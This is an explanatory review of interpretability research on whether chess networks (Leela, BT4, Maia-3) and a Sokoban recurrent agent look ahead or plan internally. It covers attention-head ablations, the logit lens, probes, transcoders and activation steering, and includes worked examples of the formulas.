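To tell whether a rook on h4 would give checkmate, the network has to compute which squares the rook would attack. Many of Leela's attention heads look suited to this, because their attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. By looking through examples, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

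Their test blocks the consequences of the third move while leaving the move itself visible. If the third move is a rook move, they cut every entry through which the rook heads carry information out of its target square, except the entry leading back to the square the rook came from. They ran this only on puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that there would be consequences left to consider. (That excludes the example, which ends with the rook's checkmate.)

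In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did cutting the matching heads at a random square. This effect is much more widespread than that of the single L12H12 entry, but the intervention is larger and may also remove information about the current board, such as which pieces already guard h4.

These interventions are good second-grade evidence that, in many hard tactical puzzles, Leela's choice depends on information at the square where its next piece will land. The later conference version of the paper reports that the results extend to the value head, and Jenner and colleagues think this is because the value head shares most of the network with the policy. None of the interventions makes Leela represent a different future move and then act on it. It is therefore a matter of interpretation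 whether the information at h4 is about a future move, and the main objection concerns that interpretation.

### Calculating or recognizing?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong user p.b., argues that Leela may simply have learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. p.b. had already described this idea in the comments on Jenner's post, using the knight sacrifice as the example.

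Such a network first learns that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the open file. With more training, it learns that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough games, it has learned the conditions in detail, although it never works through the moves.

This network would also need information about whether the rook can use h4, so damaging the information at h4 would hurt it too. In p.b.'s view, these methods can't distinguish the two accounts even in principle, because both require the same information. The accounts differ in how the network obtains it. A network that calculates can put familiar steps together into a combination it has never seen, whereas one that recognizes patterns needs examples of each combination.

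Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between matching narrow patterns and running a general algorithm. A network might recognize a particular sacrifice only on exact squares, or also in mirror image, or it might recognize any rook checkmate along a file, or rook checkmates in general. The algorithm at the far end of the range would succeed or fail depending only on how many moves it must consider. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and thought the attention heads were evidence against very narrow patterns because the same heads operate across many kinds of position.

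That is a fair point, but it does not rule out p.b.'s account. The network could use shared heads to work out which squares a rook reaches and still rely on memorized lists of when a sacrifice works. To distinguish look-ahead from memorization, p.b. proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, with one tactical theme removed from the checkmate examples only. The network would still learn which moves to play in that theme. It should then predict the checkmate if it can follow those moves to the final position, but not if it relies on memorized patterns.

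Jenner expected the network to succeed when the theme was narrow and was less sure about broader themes. He added that the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions shared. If both were simple readouts from a common network, the checkmate prediction could generalize without any step-by-step calculation, so even a success might not settle whether the network looks ahead.

### A test on composed problems

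In the post, p.b. tried a behavioral test based on the idea that someone who finds a checkmate by calculating it also knows that the position is winning. If Leela's policy picks the right first move because the network has calculated the mate, the value head should rate the position as clearly winning.

The test used composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and have solutions that are hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German problem-chess association, then removed those with nonstandard rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. Of the 54,424 that remained, 1,895 had exactly one winning move, always for White. Leela chose that move in a little over half of those 1,895.

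Three results seemed to be evidence against calculation. Leela found the first move of long forced checkmates more often than that of short ones, although long ones are harder to calculate. When it found the move, it estimated White's winning chance at only about 40% on average, whatever the checkmate's length, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. In problems where White was far behind in material, its estimate fell to about zero even when it chose the right move.

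The result about length is the weakest. As p.b. points out, composers have fewer moves to work with in a short problem, so they probably make its first move more surprising. The 40% figure is stronger evidence. A network that had followed these lines to checkmate should have put White's chances near 100%, so Leela seems to have found the first move some other way in most of them.

Jenner thought the problems were too hard for Leela, which often gets the first move right by luck because the move looks natural. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. p.b. had considered doing the same, but worried that it would look like choosing positions that such networks are bad at.

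p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success, while allowing that it might contribute occasionally. Jenner thought "ruling out" was too strong on the basis of such unusual positions. But he also found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The two disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Comparing the policy with the value head on the 22,500 filtered puzzles would be a fairer test of the original paper, because those are the positions where it claims to have found look-ahead.

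### Seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same tools to longer lines in the same network. Because results differed so much between types of puzzle, Cruz labeled each line by the squares where the pieces land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112, because the first two moves both land on g6 and the third lands on a different square.

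For lines of five moves, the effect of patching the fifth move's target depended heavily on the pattern:

| Landing squares | What happens before and on the fifth move | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, then the solver plays elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent moves somewhere new, then the solver plays elsewhere | Moderate |
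| 11233 | The opponent moves somewhere new, then the solver captures on that square | Barely any |

The same ordering holds for the third move, and partly for the seventh. L12H12 also follows this ordering. In suitable positions, it carries information to the first move's target square from the target squares of the third and fifth moves, and a little from the seventh's. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has learned general rules about sequences of captures that apply however far ahead the captures occur.

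If that is right, it is evidence that the network does not memorize each combination separately. But Cruz formed the hypothesis from these same results, and several patterns do not fit it. In 12334, for example, L12H12 should draw mainly on the fifth move but draws on the third. Which heads matter also depends on the position. L12H17 matters more in positions without a checkmate and L12H12 in positions with one, while no single head matters much in three-move lines of the forms 122 and 123.

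The evidence that Leela considers the seventh move is weak. Patching the move's target square had a small effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe could find that square only slightly more accurately in Leela than in a network with random weights. Cruz also had to loosen the filter to get 2,200 puzzles of this length. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Leela had to be confident only about the first three moves. Some of the lines may therefore continue with moves Leela would not have found, which could make the seventh move harder to detect even if Leela does look that far ahead.

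The evidence for the fifth move is much better, though it depends on the position. Cruz acknowledges that none of these results can distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Two lines at once

Search requires considering more than one line of play. A commenter on Jenner's post reasoned that a network able to follow one line should have enough capacity to follow several in parallel, and suggested looking for them.

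Cruz looked for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, each move led to its own clear continuation, and the solver's four target squares were all different. Only 609 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions, and the published results come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

In positions with two alternative lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes that Leela considers alternative lines and their longer-term consequences.

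Part of this result is automatic, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose A and B have equal logits and no other move matters, so each has a 50% probability. If patching B's third move lowers B's logit by 1, A's probability rises to 73%, even though nothing the network computed about A has changed. The experiment suggests that later moves in both lines affect Leela's output, but it does not show that the network compares the lines before the final softmax. Cruz found that L12H12 carried information within each line in these puzzles, with no significant exchange between the lines.

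Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, which the team tried on a few puzzles but never published. In each puzzle, either of two first moves would start a winning sequence. Leela's value estimate stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. An OR gate would behave this way, which suggests that the value estimate depends on both winning lines. The team didn't pursue the test because they had no reliable way to find many such puzzles automatically.

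Even if these results hold up, comparing two short lines is much more limited than a general search, which could start from an unfamiliar position and continue until it found an answer. Leela's design makes such a search difficult because each layer has its own weights and runs only once per position. Leela therefore can't repeat a step of calculation as many times as needed, as a tree search can. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, runs the same layers several times before each move.

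Cruz's last experiment is a small test of Leela on unfamiliar positions. The Lichess database seems to contain no puzzles of the 112 type in which two different first moves both force checkmate on the third move, so Cruz composed some. In at least one, a relatively simple position, Leela played neither of these moves. Its training rewards winning rather than winning quickly, so it may have picked another good move. But a program that searched just three moves deep would have found both checkmates.

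## Why does Leela sometimes reject a winning move it has found?

In some of the puzzles that Leela fails, a middle layer already favors the winning move, but later layers replace it with another. Sandmann and colleagues found these "forgotten puzzles" in the same network that Jenner's team had searched for look-ahead, in work first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play, which overrides the right move after look-ahead has found it.

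### Reading a move from every layer

The finding depends on the logit lens, which is harder to apply to Leela than to most transformers. Networks like this one keep their activations at a standard size by normalizing them. Most recent language models normalize only the copy of the residual stream that each component reads, so the stream itself stays a simple running total. Leela normalizes the stream itself:

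new stream = normalize(old stream + component's output)

The policy head normally receives activations that have gone through all of these normalization steps. Activations taken after layer 6 have missed 16 of them, two for each of the eight layers that follow (Leela's 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14). Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the outputs of the later components to zero but kept the normalization steps, then passed all 64 squares to the policy head as usual. They left out the constants that these steps add, but including them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

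Some versions of the lens train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output. This training would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that matter here.

In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing a knight. The input encoding favors queen moves, and the early layers favor captures. The knight sacrifice leads briefly at layer 6, but by layer 9 the top choice is a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it is a quiet rook move with 51.7% probability. The sacrifice leads again at layer 13 with 49.2% and ends at 87.5%, so Leela can drop a right answer and return to it.

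The researchers measured how well each layer plays by entering the 16 resulting policies in a tournament, along with a Leela network of known strength. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
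| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2,268 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide the improvement across Leela's layers into three phases: a fast rise up to layer 5, a plateau until about layer 10, and a steep rise from layer 11. Bots that played each layer's moves on Lichess showed a similar late rise.

The middle layers may contribute more than the plateau indicates, because the policy head may not be able to decode what they compute. Some of the late rise could come from converting that information into a form the policy head can decode.

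### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the policy at some earlier layer solves it but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles as Jenner's team had, but kept the 8,648 that were forgotten. The same filters leave 23,601 solved puzzles. The researchers also required Leela to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played, so Leela can finish these combinations if someone else plays the first move.

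The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% and is a capture in 77.9%, but Leela plays a quiet move in 68.3%. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In one position, Black has a mate in two that starts with the queen capturing on f1 with check. This move's probability is 45.7% after layer 0 and 88.3% after layer 12. It then falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where the most likely move is the queen's retreat to c8, at 37.0%.

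The capture's early lead doesn't necessarily show that Leela had found the solution. A single layer of attention is unlikely to have computed Black's follow-up, and the early layers favor captures in general. Each puzzle also has 15 earlier policies, counting the input encoding, so one of them will sometimes produce the right move by chance.

The value head also missed the win in this position, giving Black a 96.0% chance of losing before the capture and a 99.8% chance of winning after it. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after Leela's move. However, each of these ratings comes from a separate pass through the network, on a board where the move has already been made, so they show that Leela recognizes the win one move later. The LessWrong user p.b. had used the same kind of gap between the policy and the value head to argue that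 Leela doesn't calculate its checkmates.

### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Repeating the look-ahead tests from the solved puzzles gives better evidence that more than luck is involved. Sandmann and colleagues reasoned that Leela still gives a rejected move some probability. If look-ahead supplies part of that probability, damaging look-ahead should lower it further.

In the forgotten puzzles, as in the solved ones, patching the square where the third move lands had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The positions themselves may explain part of that gap, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

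The researchers also cut the one entry in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5. In 61.6%, this cut had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together.

In the queen example, cutting the entry lowers the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The odds fall from about 1/16 to 1/99, a factor of about 6, so their natural logarithm falls by about 1.8. The reported drop is 1.79, calculated from unrounded probabilities. Information about the follow-up therefore still raised the capture's probability in the final output, but other influences outweighed it.

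The researchers also tested more directly whether the earlier success depended on this information. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the L12H12 entry, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, either other components carried the same information or the move ranked first for simpler reasons.

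Look-ahead therefore operates in many forgotten puzzles, and the evidence for this is of the second grade. The tests support the stronger claim, that look-ahead had solved the puzzle, in only some cases.

### A late shift towards safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the attention step of the last layer, so the MLP that follows must be what displaces it. To find out what kind of move the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's scoring formula, the same source that McGrath and colleagues used for their concept probes. They did not train probes. For each concept *c*, they measured how much a layer's preferred moves would change it:

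preference = Σ (layer's probability for the move) × (c after the move − c before it)

Suppose a player has only two moves. One improves the safety of the player's own king by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and the other worsens it by 10. A layer that gives the first move a probability of 25% has a preference of 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5. A layer that gives it 75% has a preference of 12.5.

The early and middle layers favored making threats and exposing the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end of the network, the averages for the four concepts were similar, so the shift is from attack to a balance of attack and defense.

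This only describes the moves, so the researchers tested the explanation by steering. They computed the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the final policy's preference for a concept, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and added it during play:

new activations = old activations + α × (typical length of the activations) × (direction with length 1)

The best result came at layer 13, from making the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, with a strength of α = −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela then solved 519 that it had failed and failed 129 that it had solved. The researchers chose the strength on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, over 200 random splits, and the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, Leela also solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

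Random directions of the same length helped much less, so the gain depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size. For all four concepts, the change that helped was towards attack. This is good second-grade evidence that a direction related to safety can determine whether Leela plays these moves.

The steering result is weaker evidence that steering undoes an override. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. By those percentages, about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles, and the other 240 or so had no earlier solution to restore. A push towards attacking moves will solve puzzles whose answer is an attacking move, which is often the case. A more specific test would remove only what the last MLP adds along the safety direction and check whether the right move keeps its lead.

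### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy learned to match tree searches, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the search itself favors the safe move. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Leela would therefore have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. The researchers think the positions most likely never came up, and that the late shift is a habit that works well in ordinary games.

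In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the network's output before its last layer was closer to the search result than its final output was. This is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, since the set contains only those in which an earlier output was right and the final one was wrong. The last layer helped the search find the right move sooner on solved puzzles but delayed it on forgotten ones, although enough search still found the move.

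Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in each of the four other Leela networks they examined, which had 10 to 15 layers, but the look-ahead and steering experiments used only one network. Stockfish's terms are a human approximation of whatever the network represents, and they measure the position just one move ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements the preference for safety. Nobody has identified which neurons in the last MLP lower the right move's score, or what activates them, so the account does not reach the third grade.

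### Tracing a decision through BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual decisions through every layer of BT4, another Leela network. BT4 has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and they also ran it without tree search.

They approximated each component with a sparse substitute whose parts are easier to interpret. For the MLPs they used transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input *x* and predicts its output:

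z = the 30 largest entries of (Ex + b), with the rest set to zero

output ≈ Dz + c

The matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* are learned. Each transcoder has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active at any one square.

For attention, Lin and colleagues used a sparse attention module in which every feature moves a single number between squares:

activation at square i = Σ over squares j of (attention from i to j) × (value at j)

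If the attention weight from h7 to a bishop's square is 0.6 and the value at the bishop's square is 5, the bishop's square contributes 3 to the activation at h7. Calculating these contributions gives a list of the squares that activated each feature.

The researchers then built what they call a reasoning pathway for each candidate move:

1. Remove each active feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, and record how the move's probability changes.
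2. Keep the 200 features with the largest effects.
3. Remove each of these again, and connect it to any later feature whose activation changes by more than 10%.
4. Group features with related meanings, so that a person can read the result.

The edits take place in the original network, so their effects on its moves are real. But a pathway can include only what the substitutes capture, and for some components the substitutes explain as little as about 60% of the variance in the output.

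Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each feature to check their description of it. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Feature | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square where the preferred move lands | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square the preferred move starts from | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
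| Square where own queen or rook gives checkmate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Features for single pieces fit their descriptions perfectly, but the input already contains the pieces' positions. The rules describing the two tactical features are only approximate, and about a third of those features' activations do not fit them. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to the network splitting a concept among several narrower features.

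One pathway supports the earlier evidence for look-ahead. It involves a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, like the main example from Jenner's team. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carried information from there to g6. This is a single case, but it comes from a different network, and the method used to find it did not start from the square of the third move.

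The pathways for the network's two top-ranked moves shared an average of only 7% of their combined features, though this is well above the 0.17% expected for random sets. Lin and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that BT4 evaluates moves in parallel. However, the policy head computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares, so different moves would rely on partly different features even if the network never compared them.

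### A missed mate in one

BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one, but Lin and colleagues examine a position where it misses one. White's queen on h3, protected by a bishop on d3, can capture the pawn on h7 with checkmate. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

BT4 does represent much of what makes the checkmate work. Attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information from the bishop's square to h7, and cutting those connections lowers the checkmate's probability to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends along its row. It is active at g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not at h7. Copying that activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, lowers the probability to 9.3%.

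A pawn on g2, next to White's king, had the largest effect on the checkmate's probability. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn there but removing a layer-0 feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues call this "defensive fixation". In their account, the pawn protects White's queen and shields the king, so the network treats White's position as stable and favors cautious moves over the immediate win. Without the pawn, the network switches to the checkmate.

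The experiments on the intermediate steps support this explanation only weakly. Steering the feature for a protected queen raised the checkmate's probability by about 3.6 percentage points. Marking g7 as open to attack by the rook lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Removing the pawn feature raised the checkmate's probability by almost 62 points, so most of that feature's effect must bypass these steps.

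The logits also suggest a simpler explanation. Removing the feature raised the checkmate's logit by 1.5, but lowered the pawn capture's by 3.1 and the queen capture's by 4.2. White's queen is unprotected without the g2 pawn, so the other moves may be worse in the changed position. The network could then prefer the checkmate for that reason, even if it had not been too defensive before.

This case does not support the safety explanation, although it resembles the forgotten puzzles in that a Leela network ranks another move above a forced checkmate and defense seems to be involved. The moves that BT4 ranks higher are captures, one of them with check, while the typical replacement in a forgotten puzzle is a quiet move. The key feature is in BT4's first layer, whereas the override in the other network happens mostly in its last layer. Lin and colleagues also do not report that the checkmate ranked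 first at some middle layer and was then overtaken.

Sandmann and colleagues recovered solutions by reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, but Lin and colleagues recovered one by removing a defender, which they say makes the network treat White's position as more dangerous. Reading BT4's layers with the logit lens in this position, and then steering the network away from safety, would show whether the two findings have a common cause.

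### Skill and depth in Maia-3

In the forgotten-puzzle study, Leela's last few layers account for much of its playing strength. The study compares truncated versions of one network, so it can't show whether a complete network relies more on its deep layers when it plays better. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tests this on Maia-3, a network with eight layers of 16 attention heads each. Maia-3 learned by imitating human players at different levels, not by reinforcement learning. It takes an Elo rating as an input, which changes how well it plays without changing its weights.

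The main test used forks, moves with which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. Litman collected 500 forks each for pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. He ablated each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the fork's logit. A weighted average then gives the typical depth of the heads that matter:

average depth = Σ (layer number × size of the logit change) / Σ (size of the logit change)

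If ablating a head in layer 2 changes the logit by 3, ablating one in layer 6 changes it by 1, and no other head matters, the average depth is 3.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by the other three pieces. Nearly half of the increase for knights happened between 700 and 1000. The average depth rose at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. These figures come from positions where the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating, so the increase does not reflect a change of move.

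The depth might only reflect how strongly the network favors a move. To check this, Litman repeated the measurement on blunders in the same positions. Maia-3 played the blunders less often as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Some of the shift is therefore general, and forks show an additional shift beyond it. Forks also moved deeper by a different measure, the point at which the logit lens shows a fork reaching 75% of its final logit.

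The shift was similar for mates in one, two and three moves, so the harder puzzles give no evidence that Maia-3 calculates further ahead at higher ratings.

One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect. The layer-5 head's attention follows the shape of a knight's move. Based on attention patterns, Litman suggests that the early head does a basic calculation and the later heads add more specialized ones, but he has not determined what the later heads compute.

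The detailed results come from a single model size, with only initial results from a smaller and a larger one. Ablating heads one at a time could also understate the importance of any early heads that have backups. But if the result holds, a head's importance depends on the rating as well as the weights, and an ablation at one rating could miss a head that matters a lot at another.

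## Does a Sokoban agent trained without a planner make plans?

Leela's policy learned to match the results of tree searches, so any look-ahead inside it may imitate a planner. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) that plays Sokoban learned from reward alone, through model-free training, so it had no planner to imitate.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be finished. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small amount for every step, which encourages it to finish quickly. To finish a level, it may have to pass up an immediate point, because a box on the nearest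 target can block the only way to the others.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and generated the levels that later studies also use. The levels include 900,000 ordinary training levels, a medium set of levels that a small DRC failed ten times each, and a hard set of levels that a larger DRC failed ten times each.

### Three layers, three times

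The version that most of this work examines is DRC(3,3), named for its three recurrent layers and the three passes, or ticks, that it makes through them before each move. An encoder of two convolutional layers first turns the image of the board into 32 channels. Each recurrent layer, a ConvLSTM, then takes four inputs:

- the encoded board;
- its own output from the previous tick;
- the output of the layer below (the bottom layer receives the top layer's output from the previous tick);
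- the average and maximum of each of its channels over the whole board, mixed by learned weights and copied to every square.

The 3×3 kernels move information only one square per layer, so the last input is a shortcut across the board.

Each layer stores 32 channels of numbers called its cell state. From its inputs, it computes a candidate update and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for every channel and square:

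new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate

output = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

Suppose one channel of the cell state is 2 at some square, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.8, the layer outputs 0.8 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.69. A forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 would leave the old cell state almost unchanged.

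After the third tick, the top layer's output and the encoded board feed a layer of 256 units, which produces a score for each action and a value estimate. The network has about 1.3 million parameters.

### The behavioral case

Guez and colleagues tested whether the DRC has three properties that a planner should have: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data, and performing better with more time to compute. They deliberately avoided defining planning by what happens inside an agent.

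DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels after a billion steps of training. A ResNet, a large convolutional network without memory, solved 96%, and agents with built-in planning machinery solved between 56% and 84%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had seen, whereas the one-layer, one-tick DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. DRC(3,3) trained on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5 points on levels with seven.

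Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. The extra steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by about 5 points, but they did not help a recurrent network that lacked the grid layout. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later trained their own DRC(3,3) and measured a gain of 4.7 points from six thinking steps.

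The gain from extra thinking time suggests planning more than the other results do, because the agent sees nothing new in the level while it waits. But the extra ticks may only give information time to spread across the board. The ResNet's 96% solve rate also shows that an agent can solve most ordinary levels in a single pass.

### A map of arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels, and guessed that it would store a plan as labels on individual squares. They tested two such labels:

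- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".
- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".

The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended. They trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 cell-state numbers at that square in one layer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five labels. The scores below are for the second layer.

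| Label | Probe sees | Cell state | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Adding the neighboring squares to the input improves the raw-board probe a lot but the cell-state probe very little, so the network seems to store each label at the square it describes.

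The raw board is a weak baseline because a probe given only one square has no information about the walls and targets elsewhere. An untrained DRC would be a better baseline because, like the trained one, it mixes information from across the board. The closest available comparison is a series of snapshots from the first 50 million training steps, over which probe scores rose quickly. But the labels record each snapshot's own future behavior, so the early scores may be lower just because a barely trained agent is harder to predict.

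Bush and colleagues also tested the rival idea that the network stores a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes on a layer's entire cell state predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore looks more like a map of arrows than a list of moves. The map alone does not determine the order of the moves, since several boxes may have arrows at once.

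### Watching the arrows change

In many examples, the arrows decoded after every tick form chains that grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet.

Some chains also change over time. In one level, the arrows first marked a route for a box down a corridor to the nearest target. That route can't work because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get behind it to push. Within a few ticks, the arrows marked a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows changed to lead boxes to different targets. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating its plans, and they compare the whole process to a parallel search from both ends.

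The researchers drew most of these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples can't show how often such revisions happen. They did measure the effect of extra computation over 1,000 episodes. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded arrows became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

### Sending the agent the long way round

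Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they affect behavior. A probe has one vector of 32 weights for each label, and adding a label's vector to the cell state at a square pushes the network towards that label there.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them, the agent had to choose how to walk to the boxes, and in the other half, how to push one box to its target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the edits used random vectors of similar size instead.

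| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly from one vector to the next. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. When the researchers added only arrows, without the "never" vectors, the edits worked less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's.

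A further set of levels makes a better test, because the edit has to improve the agent's play. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. If the agent pushes that box onto the target right away, it seals off a second box at the far end. The agent solved none of the 200 levels without thinking time, and most of them with it. Adding an arrow that marked the agent's future path into the corridor, or one that marked a push moving the first box out of the way, could make it solve the levels without thinking time. In the second layer, the path arrow was highly effective, but the box arrow did no better than a random vector.

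This is strong evidence of the second grade. Putting an arrow in the right place had roughly the same effect as giving the agent extra thinking time, which suggests that thinking time helps by improving the arrows.

Over the first 50 million steps of training, snapshots with more readable arrows also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. This is weaker evidence that the agent plans, since any two abilities that improve with training will be correlated.

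### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and used levels from the hard set, where greedy play fails. Their box probe reads all three layers at a square and predicts which way a box will next be pushed off it, with an F1 score of 86.4%. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That figure counts only moves that happened, so it leaves out predicted moves that the agent later abandoned. In one level, the probe predicted that a box would go down and then right, but the agent eventually pushed it another way.

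Their interventions were also more precise. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raises a label's score to a chosen value α. If *p* is the probe's weight vector and *h* the activations,

new h = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (−1, 2), the score p·h is 5. Adding p to h once raises the score by ‖p‖² = 25, so the new activations (2, 6) score 30. The method also sets the scores of the competing labels to zero.

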